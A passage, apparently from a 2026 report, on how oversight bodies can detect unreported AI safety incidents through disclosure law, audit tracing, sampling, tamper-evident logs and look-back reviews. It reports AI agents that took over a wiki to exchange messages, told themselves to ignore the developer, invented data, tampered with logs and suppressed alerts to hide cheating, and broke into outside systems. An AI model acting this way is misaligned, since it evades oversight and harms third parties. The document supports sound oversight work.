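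Outsiders cannot see how many reports the office has received from any one company. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer, the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office publishes only an annual summary that does not identify companies. Confidentiality may encourage candid reports, but it also prevents a researcher who discovers an incident from checking whether the company reported it.

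A company's own definitions can also reduce the number of incidents it reports. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective later found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt deleted pages from the site's history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had not told the public about the takeover.

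According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it had stayed silent because the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

The first reason leaves out incidents that do not fit an existing category. Agents that fill an abandoned wiki with messages have acted without their developer's authorisation, even if they stole no data. The European code might not have covered this episode either, since The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that it does not fit cleanly into the code's categories of security breach and serious harm.

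The second reason, that a repeat is old news, may be defensible for public announcements, where one account of a behaviour can be enough to warn other developers. An oversight body has a stronger reason to ask for repeats, because they can show that a behaviour is common or that an earlier fix failed. If staff tell a board committee about the first message board and leave out the next ten as duplicates, the committee will believe the company fixed the problem.

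Reuters reported, according to The Next Web, that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki incident for weeks. The case therefore does not establish that anyone inside the company failed to escalate it. Executives had the information and decided that it was not the kind of thing they needed to disclose. For the same reason, a board committee that relied on those executives might not have been told.

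### What companies require of themselves

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an internal plan for AI safety incidents and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, a report from an employee or user, or a call from a regulator or journalist. Staff then assess whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident, determine its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". They investigate it and check whether any law requires OpenAI to report it. OpenAI's staff therefore decide whether an incident meets both the company's definition and the legal one, and they report it to an outside authority only if it does.

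The framework does not name a board committee as a recipient of incident reports. Staff must present material changes in the framework itself to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee systemic risk for European purposes. The public wording does not specify any kind of incident that staff must always bring to the committee, though the unpublished details of the incident plans may be more specific.

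More exact wording would have legal force. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework is liable to the same $1 million penalty. If OpenAI's framework promised that staff would tell the committee whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, a failure to do so could violate state law even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI instead promises to escalate potential incidents "as appropriate", and an attorney general would find it hard to show that it had broken that promise. The penalty also gives companies a reason to keep such promises vague.

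OpenAI added a voluntary public reporting system on 16 September 2026, after the criticism over the wiki. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company defines misalignment as any behaviour that departs from a model's instructions, its safety limits or the goals its developers intended. This definition is far wider than California's because it requires neither an injury nor a breached system. It seems to cover both the wiki and the message boards.

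Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They then put the case on a track that determines when the public will hear of it:

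| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, particularly those that involve third parties | No fixed date |

The Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track with no fixed date. There is good reason to take longer over such a case, since a hasty account could expose a weakness that the victim has not yet repaired. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends. But legal and security obligations can delay the details, and OpenAI has set itself no deadline for the incidents that matter most to outsiders.

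If safety staff decide against publication, an employee who disagrees can take the matter to senior leadership. This provides a useful second look at the decision, but it would not help much if senior leaders themselves wanted to keep the incident quiet, because the dispute stays within the management chain.

The first six reports include cases that a narrower rule would probably have missed. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself into the summaries it uses to continue long tasks, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched public software repositories for exposed access keys, failed to get the information it needed, and then invented earnings data. Models also uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, once in October 2025 and once in January 2026. The October case became public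 about eleven months after it happened.

OpenAI cautions that the reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often its models misbehave. An oversight body therefore cannot use them to estimate how many incidents it should expect to hear about in a quarter. It would need to know how many cases employees flagged, how many of them the safety leaders declined to investigate, and how many they investigated but did not publish. These figures would be far more useful for assessing the reporting channel than the six completed reports.

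OpenAI's planned severity-based triggers for escalation could do more for internal oversight than the public framework, depending largely on how they are worded. A reviewer can check the logs for a trigger such as "an agent sent data to an address outside its sandbox". If the trigger were instead "an agent showed serious misalignment", on-call staff would have to make the same kind of judgement as they did on 27 June, when they let the hacking test continue.

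Employees at OpenAI can also raise concerns through a route that may lead to the board. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) requires managers to escalate issues promptly through the proper channels. AIWI, an AI whistleblowing organisation, notes that the policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, reviewed by experts and senior leaders and potentially by the Safety and Security Committee. The on-call staff who judged the June test safe to continue would have had no reason to use this route, because it begins with an employee who thinks something is wrong.

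The Future of Life Institute found no public reporting framework at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta in late 2025. Anthropic and Google have committed through the European code to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Meta has not made that commitment, though the AI Act still binds it. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the code may receive more requests for information because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

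These commitments cover reports to a government office but do not specify who inside each company must be told of an incident. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's competitors Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed similar incidents to the public months after they happened. Their boards may have known about the incidents much earlier.

### What the recipients can check

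A report to California's Office of Emergency Services can be very short. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, it must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. This is enough for the office to start a conversation with the developer, but it does not include a list of the alerts that the developer examined and decided not to report.

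The office can also learn of incidents from members of the public, who can report them through the same mechanism. A hacked company or an outside researcher could therefore reveal an incident that the developer left out. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a summary discussed agents that had evaded monitoring and the office had received no incident report, it could ask why. But the developer writes the summaries too, and an event that its staff kept out of the incident reports could easily be missing from them.

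ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI had reason to stress the law's weaknesses because it opposed making SB 53 the national standard, but events in 2026 support its argument. Hugging Face announced its own breach before OpenAI knew who was responsible, and outside researchers found the wiki. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after third parties had reported it.

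Once the attorney general had grounds for suspicion, he could subpoena documents to check the company's account, though OpenAI and the state disagree about how fully the company answered. Subpoenas are also a slow way to check whether a record is complete. An investigator has to know roughly what to ask for, and he has no reason to begin if nobody outside the company has noticed an incident.

The European AI Office can get more information. A signatory's report must include an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events, and any patterns the company found by monitoring its model after release. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also track and document serious incidents and keep that documentation for at least five years, so the office could ask for it and compare it with the reports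 it has received.

Even this comparison would miss an incident that staff had misjudged at the start. If an engineer closed an alert as expected behaviour, the company would have had no reason to document a serious incident. The office can also seek access to a model to evaluate it, but an evaluation would measure the model's capabilities and would not reveal what it did during a particular test in July. To find the omission, the office would have to request the alert logs and have staff who could interpret them.

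Singer and colleagues are more optimistic about California's approach than ARI. They describe SB 53 as a system that relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. But they conclude that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They treat the law as a first step whose results depend on how the state carries it out, including how it triages information about incidents.

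If a developer claims that its monitoring catches 95% of escape attempts, an expert with access to the system can test the claim. But a developer that fails to report an incident has usually made no specific claim to test. A government could require one in the form of a nil return, a signed statement that there were no reportable incidents in a given period. A false statement might then carry its own penalty, but someone would still need access to the underlying records to show that it was false.

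A company's oversight body can adopt better rules without waiting for a legislature. It can require staff to report every sandbox escape, including repeats and those that hurt no one. It can also ask for access to the alerts and closed tickets from which the company selects its reports. California's Office of Emergency Services does not receive this access.

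## How can a reviewer trace raw records to see whether each incident was escalated?

A company's alert logs, tickets and chat messages can hold evidence of incidents that its oversight body never heard about. Tracing means following these records forward to check whether each one that should have led to a report did. Auditors use this method to find transactions missing from a company's accounts, and drug companies use a version of it to find unreported harm to patients. No AI developer appears to have published the results of such a check on its safety incidents.

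### The direction of the test

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, separates two claims that a company makes when it publishes accounts. Existence means that the recorded transactions happened, and completeness means that none are missing.

An auditor tests existence by picking entries in the accounts and looking for the invoice or contract behind each one. To test completeness, she starts with the documents that transactions leave behind and checks whether each transaction appears in the accounts.

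According to the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor looking for omitted items has to sample from a source that includes them, because sampling the recorded items cannot detect them. For example, she can sample shipping documents to find unrecorded sales, or payments made after the end of the year to find unrecorded purchases.

British and Australian auditing standards take the same approach. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020) calls this the "direction of testing", and the AUASB's *ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* tells auditors testing completeness to select from items they expect to find in the accounts. The IAASB (2026) is consulting on revisions to its international standards, on which both are based, so the wording may change.

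Suppose an oversight committee received 40 incident reports in a quarter, and a reviewer compares each one with the original logs. She may find that all 40 are accurate, but however carefully she checks them, she cannot find an incident that staff failed to report, because it is not among the 40.

ACCA, a professional body for accountants, describes auditors who checked a company's recorded debts to suppliers against invoices when they should have been looking for unrecorded debts. A reviewer at an AI developer could easily make the same mistake by starting from finished reports, which are much easier to obtain and read than alert logs.

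Checking reports against the logs is still worthwhile as a test of their accuracy.

### Finding the records

The reviewer begins by listing every system that could hold evidence of an incident. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack gives an idea of how many such systems there can be.

| Where to look | What an incident can leave there | Example from OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alerts | The original signal and the decision to close it | The port-sweep alert of 27 June; an alert on 19 July about unusual activity involving access rights |
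| Security tickets | A description, a severity and a closing note | The unauthorised user account found on 5 July |
| Chat channels and on-call notes | What responders believed and whom they told | The advice in June that the test did not need to stop, if anyone wrote it down |
| Halted runs | When staff stopped a run and why | The hacking tests that responders stopped on 19 July |
| Outage reviews | The cause of a service failure | The Artifactory failure of 4 July |
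| Access revocations | Which passwords or accounts staff cancelled | The 22 administrator accounts, created by models, that responders removed on 20 July |
| Network and web-cache logs | Connections that may not have raised any alert | The requests of 26 May to create and write to a repository on Hugging Face |

Staff create some of these records for reasons unrelated to safety reporting. An engineer who closes an alert as expected behaviour may still have to cancel a stolen password or explain why a server failed. The reviewer can therefore take every halted run, outage and emergency revocation in the quarter and ask what caused it. She should also compare her list of systems with the company's software inventory, in case the safety team has forgotten one.

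The team under review should not choose which records the reviewer sees. According to the PCAOB, evidence that an auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. The simplest arrangement is to give the reviewer read-only access to the logs so that she can run her own searches. If security rules prevent this, she can watch an engineer run a search that she has written.

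She then has to check that the search returned everything because, as the FRC warns, test results are less reliable if the list of items is incomplete. If the quarter's tickets are numbered from 8,001 to 8,600 and her file contains 588 of them, she can ask about the missing 12. She can also check whether the file includes a few incidents she knows about from other sources, such as a complaint from another company.

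Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list logs and monitoring systems among the technical information that auditors might use. They argue that technical access makes an audit's conclusions more reliable but increases the risk of leaks. To reduce this risk, they suggest limiting how long auditors have access or having them work in a secure room.

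The company also has to keep the records until the review. The FRC notes that companies may be unable to retrieve some electronic information after a certain period, and that an auditor may need to ask them to keep it. Complete transcripts of AI agents' work take up a lot of storage, so a developer might delete them after a few weeks. A reviewer who plans to examine a quarter's transcripts should ask the company to keep them when the quarter begins.

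### Matching the records, as drug trials do

In a drug trial, the doctors treating patients record serious adverse events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, in the trial's clinical database. The drug company's safety staff often keep a separate database of the events reported to them. An event that appears only in the clinical database may never have reached the safety staff.

*Serious Adverse Event Data Reconciliation* (2023), a chapter of professional guidance for people who manage trial data, explains how to compare a trial's clinical database with its safety database. Staff match events by patient number, diagnosis, start date, severity and outcome. If an event appears only in the clinical database, they record it as "potentially unreported" and send copies of the patient's forms to the safety team. They also investigate events that appear only in the safety database. They repeat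 the comparison several times during the trial, and trained staff review the differences.

An AI developer's alerts and tickets correspond to the clinical database, and its escalation register corresponds to the safety database. The register is a dated list of every incident that staff passed to the oversight body. The reviewer can match alerts and tickets to register entries by test run, model, affected system and time. A serious ticket with no matching entry may be an incident that staff did not escalate.

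If an entry in the register has no matching alert or ticket, an employee may have reported by telephone something that no monitor detected, or the reviewer may have left a system off her list.

The same event can appear in both records with different details. The National Cancer Institute's *Monday Morning Practice Pearls #67* lists differences in an event's severity grade or presumed cause among the discrepancies staff should look for. At an AI developer, a ticket might list an agent as the cause of an intrusion, while the register lists a badly configured server.

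The drug-trial guidance also recommends that staff who enter or change data be able to edit only one of the two databases. An engineer who could edit both the alert log and the escalation register could make them agree after the fact.

Software can do much of the matching. In a test of one such tool, *RECONCILIAID*, a novice data manager completed three comparisons in 29 minutes, compared with 134 minutes by hand, and made fewer mistakes. One person doing three comparisons is weak evidence, but computers are generally good at matching lists. A developer could run the comparison every night, so an alert like the one of 27 June would not have to wait for a quarterly review.

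The method will probably work less well at an AI developer than in a drug trial. A trial has a list of patients and a schedule of visits, so staff can notice that a form is missing, but an AI developer has no comparable list of expected incidents. A single incident can also set off hundreds of alerts, which makes it easy to match an alert to the wrong entry.

Suppose OpenAI's register had contained an entry for 5 July that read "software store compromised, rebuilt". A program that matched records by system and date might have linked the alert of 27 June to this entry and marked the alert as reported. But nobody reading the entry would have learned that agents were using the store to exchange messages. Before accepting a match, the reviewer has to check that the entry includes whatever made the alert reportable.

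### Judging the unmatched records again

Most unmatched alerts will be false alarms, and the reviewer has to find the ones that are not. She should read the log before the closing note, since a note such as "expected behaviour" could influence her. She then applies the company's written reporting rule. Two reviewers working separately are better than one, with a third to settle disagreements.

Sometimes the log will be missing or unreadable. The PCAOB says that auditors testing whether staff followed a procedure should ordinarily count any item they cannot examine as a failure. An oversight body should adopt the same rule, because otherwise a team could improve its results by losing its records.

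The reviewer can ask the engineer why she closed an alert, but the PCAOB does not consider staff answers alone sufficient evidence that a procedure works. The reviewer should also look for something that supports the answer, such as a message sent at the time.

The reviewer also knows what the June alert led to, as everyone at OpenAI did by September 2026, but the engineer didn't know this when she made her decision. Whether the incident should have reached the oversight body is a separate question from whether she decided reasonably given what she knew. Her reasons matter when the company decides what to fix.

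### How much a sample can prove

A reviewer who cannot read every closed alert can read a random sample. Let *q* be the share of closed alerts that staff should have escalated. One alert picked at random has a probability of 1 − *q* of being properly closed. A random sample of *n* alerts therefore misses every omission with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one omission, this probability must be no more than 0.05, which requires

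*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*)

The reviewer needs 59 alerts if *q* is 5% and 299 if it is 1%. As a rule of thumb, a sample of *n* alerts with no omissions suggests that *q* is below about 3/*n*. In a PCAOB example close to the first figure, an auditor who can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If 1% or more of the closed alerts were omissions, fewer than 5% of random samples of 299 would contain none. The 95% is not the probability that *q* is below 1%, which also depends on what the reviewer believed before she took the sample.

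In a hypothetical quarter, a developer's monitors raise 12,000 alerts. Staff open tickets for 600 of them and close the other 11,400 without a ticket. They escalate 40 of the tickets to the oversight body. The reviewer reads a random sample of 299 alerts that were closed without a ticket and finds that staff closed all of them correctly.

One percent of 11,400 is 114, so the sample is compatible with about 114 omitted escalations, almost three times the 40 incidents that were escalated to the oversight body. If there were 114 omissions, and all 40 escalated incidents were reportable, the body would have received about a quarter of the reportable incidents.

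Reading more alerts raises the chance of finding an omission only slowly. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten omissions, the reviewer would have to read about 2,950 of the 11,400 alerts. If there were only one omission, she would have to read 10,830. Random sampling can show that omissions are not common, but it is a poor way to find a single serious one.

These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every omission she reads. If she recognises only 70% of them, a clean sample of 299 is compatible with about 163 omissions instead of 114.

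If the reviewer finds one omission in her sample of 299, her best estimate is about 38 omissions among all the closed alerts, and the 95% upper limit rises to about 180. She also needs to know why the omission happened, because the AUASB warns that an auditor cannot assume an error or fraud is isolated. If an engineer closed the alert because a guide said to ignore port sweeps during hacking tests, the reviewer should check all the other port sweeps from the quarter.

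### Reading the most serious alerts in full

The PCAOB advises auditors to examine every item that is too important to risk missing in a sample, and to divide the rest into groups of similar items before sampling. In the hypothetical quarter, the reviewer should start with the 560 tickets that staff did not escalate, because someone had already thought each one deserved attention. At ten minutes each, she could read them all in about 93 hours.

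Suppose 400 of the alerts closed without a ticket were severe. The reviewer could read all 400 and take a random sample of 299 from the other 11,000. The table compares this plan with two purely random samples, assuming she finds no omissions and spends ten minutes on each alert.

| Plan | Alerts read | Hours | Omissions still possible | Chance of reading any particular severe alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
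| Random sample from all 11,400 | 299 | 50 | About 114 | 2.6% |
| Larger random sample from all 11,400 | 699 | 117 | About 49 | 6.1% |
| All 400 severe alerts and a random 299 of the rest | 699 | 117 | About 110, none of them severe | 100% |

For the same amount of work, the larger random sample gives a tighter limit on the total number of omissions, but the combined plan is much better at finding serious ones if the severity ratings are reliable. If there were 20 omissions and 15 were among the severe alerts, the combined plan would find about 15, while the larger random sample would find about one on average. If none of the 20 were among the severe alerts, the random sample would do slightly better. An oversight body would probably prefer the combined plan, because missing one escaped agent could matter more than missing fifty minor breaches.

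The reviewer still needs to sample the other 11,000 alerts, because finding nothing wrong with the severe ones would not show that staff handled the minor ones correctly. According to the FRC, results from items an auditor picked for their importance do not apply to the items she left out.

The severity ratings are a weak point because they may come from the same monitors and engineers whose decisions the reviewer is checking. An engineer who underestimates an incident may both give it a low rating and fail to escalate it. The reviewer can instead define the severe group by facts in the logs, such as whether an agent reached an outside address, used a password it had not been given or communicated with another run. The alert of 27 June would have been in the severe group under the last criterion, whatever its rating.

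Staff should not be able to predict what the reviewer will read. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13* recommends varying the timing of tests, carrying some out unannounced, and including items that auditors would normally consider too small to test. If engineers know that the reviewer never reads alerts below a certain severity, they have a reason to rate awkward alerts below that level.

### Runs without monitoring and alerts that software discarded

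A reviewer who samples alerts learns nothing about runs that were not monitored. Chain-of-thought monitoring checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI has said that it had focused this monitoring on staff's use of models for coding inside the company, rather than on research workloads, which include training runs and tests. The events that led to the Hugging Face attack took place in research workloads.

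Those workloads had some monitoring, since a cybersecurity tool detected the port sweep in June. But a tool that monitors network traffic probably couldn't interpret a note in which one agent asks others for a file. OpenAI now aims to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to every workload in which a model can use tools.

To find the gaps, the reviewer needs a list of runs from a source other than the monitors. The system that allocates computers to jobs usually keeps one. She can mark which monitors covered each run, then read the transcripts of a random sample of the uncovered runs. She should report the coverage alongside her results. If monitors covered only 60% of runs, a clean sample of alerts supports a conclusion only about those runs.

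Coverage can also shrink after a monitor raises a flag. In the arrangement Carlucci and colleagues described, an AI model filters the flags before a human sees them. Suppose the filter had reduced 300,000 flags to the 12,000 alerts in the invented quarter. If 0.1% of the 288,000 discarded flags concerned reportable incidents, that would be 288 flags, more than seven times the number that staff escalated. The reviewer should therefore sample flags from before the filter as well as the alerts that passed through it.

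Auditors often test automated procedures lightly because, as the AUASB explains, an automated control should keep working the same way unless someone changes the program. That assumption is reasonable for a program that applies a fixed rule, but less so for an AI filter, which may give different answers to similar flags and may change whenever the developer updates the model or rewrites its instructions. The developer should record which version made each decision, so that the reviewer can sample each version's decisions separately. The reviewer can also rerun old flags through the filter to see whether the answers change.

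The reviewer could use an AI model to read all 11,400 closed alerts. If it is the same model that filtered the flags, or a closely related one, it may repeat the same mistakes. A different model would be better, but people would still have to read a random sample of the alerts it cleared. As before, even if all 299 alerts in a sample were correctly cleared, the error rate could still be about 1%.

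### Deleted and altered logs

Tracing also depends on logs staying unchanged after the company's systems write them. Employees might alter logs to hide mistakes, and AI agents might do so to hide their actions. OpenAI found that models involved in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the software grading them. As of August 2026, none of the attempts OpenAI had observed to change the record of the models' actions had affected the logs that its graders and monitors saw. This was before the finding about suppressed alerts that California cites in its complaint.

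An append-only log accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or delete old ones. Someone with enough control over the storage could still get round this restriction, so a developer can also link the entries with hashes. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, and changing even one character of the record produces a completely different code. Each entry's code depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

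*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*)

where *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ is the code for entry *i*. If someone edits entry 500, its code no longer matches, and neither does the code of any later entry. A reviewer can recalculate the codes and see where the mismatch begins.

A person who controlled the whole log could edit entry 500 and recalculate every code after it. The developer can guard against this by sending the latest code to the oversight body every day. The code reveals nothing useful about the log's contents, so sending it creates no security risk. If someone at OpenAI had rewritten an entry from 27 June after the attack became public, the recalculated codes would not have matched the code the oversight body had held since June.

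Changes made before the day's code goes out would escape this check. Sending a code every hour would leave less time to make them.

A company that hash-links its records can still delete a user's personal information when privacy law requires it. It removes the text and keeps the hash, so the reviewer will see that an entry once existed and can ask why its text is gone.

Hash-linked logs cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If an agent disables a monitor for three hours, the entries before and after the gap can still form an unbroken chain. An entry that was false when the system wrote it will also pass every check.

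The developer can make some gaps visible by having each monitor write a routine entry every minute, even when nothing is happening. A monitor that was off for three hours would then be missing about 180 entries. But if an agent suppressed a single alert and left the monitor running, the routine entries would continue, so the reviewer would have to find evidence in a system the agent did not control. In July 2026, some evidence of this kind was in Hugging Face's own records.

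## How can a reviewer find incidents that nobody reported?

Tracing alerts and tickets can find only the incidents that generated them. In adverse event reporting, companies or individuals send accounts of harm to a central office. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues describe this as passive surveillance in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. The office learns only what people choose to send or are legally required to send, so what it learns depends heavily on their incentives.

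A reviewer can look for unreported incidents by searching the original records again, without relying on anyone's report. If she has two separate searches, she can use their overlap to estimate how many incidents both missed. She can also plant fake incidents and count how many reach her. Hospitals, biologists and airports have much more experience with these methods than AI developers do.

### Searching hospital records again

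The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) audits federal health programmes. Its study *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started from a random sample of 780 patients instead of from incident reports. All were on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and had left hospital in October 2008. A first screening picked out 420 cases with signs of possible harm, such as a new diagnosis during the stay or a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians read those records and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

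HHS OIG then described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether the hospital's incident reporting system contained it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems contained 40 of them (about 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 18%). The systems contained two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system. In interviews with HHS OIG, administrators at the 34 hospitals where staff had reported an event said they relied heavily on these systems to find safety problems.

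Hospital administrators thought staff had probably not recognised 62% of all the events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Even if staff had reported all of those, the systems would have contained only 38% of the events. Most of the missing events were therefore missing because staff did not think they had to report them. None of the 34 hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to enter.

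Staff reported all five falls that injured a patient but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. A fall happens at one moment and everyone recognises it, whereas fluid overload builds up gradually and can look like part of the illness. At OpenAI, the software store's failure on 4 July resembled a fall, and staff opened a security incident the next day. The agents' message board was more like fluid overload, since it grew over weeks out of files that each looked harmless.

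The 14% may be somewhat too low. Hospitals answered about two years after the events, and some may have lost reports or withheld them over legal worries.

A 2025 follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, looked at patients discharged ten years later. Hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35%) and missed 49%, and HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The capture rate was higher than in the earlier study, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the later study also counted other surveillance systems. Severe events were still no more likely to be captured than temporary ones.

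Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five. An earlier HHS OIG review of state reporting systems found that most of the events hospitals failed to report to the states had never entered the hospitals' own systems. A regulator who audited only the outgoing reports would have missed those events too.

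*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 patient records, drawn at random from three large hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Two of these were the hospitals' own voluntary reporting and the Patient Safety Indicators, software that scans the codes hospitals assign when a patient leaves.

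The third, the Global Trigger Tool, is a way of reading patient charts quickly. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, look through a closed chart for triggers, which are clues that something may have gone wrong. Triggers include an abnormal laboratory result, a dose of an antidote, and an order to stop a drug. When reviewers find one, they investigate whether the patient came to harm and how badly. A physician then checks their conclusion.

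American Medical News (2011) broke down the results by severity:

| Harm to the patient | Global Trigger Tool | Patient Safety Indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, longer hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

At one of the hospitals, a separate team also read everything available about the same patients. Measured against that fuller review, the Trigger Tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm, the Indicators identified 5.8%, and voluntary reports identified none.

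Classen and colleagues give a combined total of 393 events, the sum of the three columns. That total is right only if no two methods found the same event, which seems unlikely, since the four deaths in the first column may well be the four in the second. Any double counting would make little difference to the main result, because staff reported only four events. All three methods also depend on written records, so even the Trigger Tool's count is a minimum.

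An AI developer could draw up its own triggers, such as an agent creating an account with an outside service, a reply from a public internet address during a run that should be offline, or the model's written reasoning about whether its target is real. Software can search every transcript for these triggers, and people can read the transcripts it flags. The readers should not see the escalation register until they have finished, or they may look hardest for the incidents they already know about.

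### Anthropic's look-back review

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began a look-back review, a search of old records for incidents that people had missed or wrongly closed. The company looked for hacking tests in which its model, Claude, had reached the internet from an environment that should have been offline.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. On the first day, reviewers found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day, they had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

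The tests ran in environments supplied by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude broke into the real company's systems in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

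Anthropic would not have discovered these break-ins by waiting for complaints. The two victims it could reach at first had not noticed anything. PyPI's security systems had removed the package automatically, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own search.

In the transcripts of all four runs against the first company, Claude eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The first of these incidents happened in April, so the evidence had been available for about three months.

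The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 299 runs would have had only a 1.3% chance of including any of them. Searching every run for a specific clue was therefore much better than sampling, provided the search really covered every run.

In a post on 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look and what to open, and it had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* (2026).

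According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), Anthropic attributes the mistake to pressure to disclose quickly, which led it to cut short its preliminary analysis and accept Claude's account of what the search had covered simply because Claude expressed belief in it.

The 141,006 runs counted in the July review were only those that its search had found, so the large number did not show that the review was thorough. An independent list of runs could have revealed the ones that the search missed. Using Claude to search for its own misbehaviour also risked repeating the model's mistakes.

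Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many. It found the four known incidents again and no new ones that it judged equally serious or worse.

That result is reassuring but has limits. Finding all four known incidents is statistically compatible with a search that detects only about 40% of incidents. The reviewers also knew what those four looked like, so they were easier to find than an incident nobody has seen. The conclusion also doesn't rule out less serious incidents, some of which might be reportable under an oversight body's own rules.

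A developer's records may also leave out tests that other organisations run on its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

### Estimating what both searches missed

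A look-back review produces a list of incidents, but the oversight body also wants to know how many the review missed. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to solve a similar problem, estimating how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many are marked. If half the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

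In the invented quarter, staff escalated 40 incidents to the oversight body. Suppose all 40 were reportable, and a second team searches transcripts and network logs without seeing the escalation register. It finds 30 reportable incidents, of which 12 are among the 40. The other 18 should have been escalated but weren't, and they bring the total found to 58.

To estimate how many incidents neither source found, let *N* be the total number of reportable incidents, *n*₁ the number escalated, *n*₂ the number the second team found, and *m* the number in both. Staff had escalated 12 of the team's 30 incidents, or 40%. If the team was just as likely to find an incident that staff had escalated as one they had not, then staff should have escalated about 40% of all incidents:

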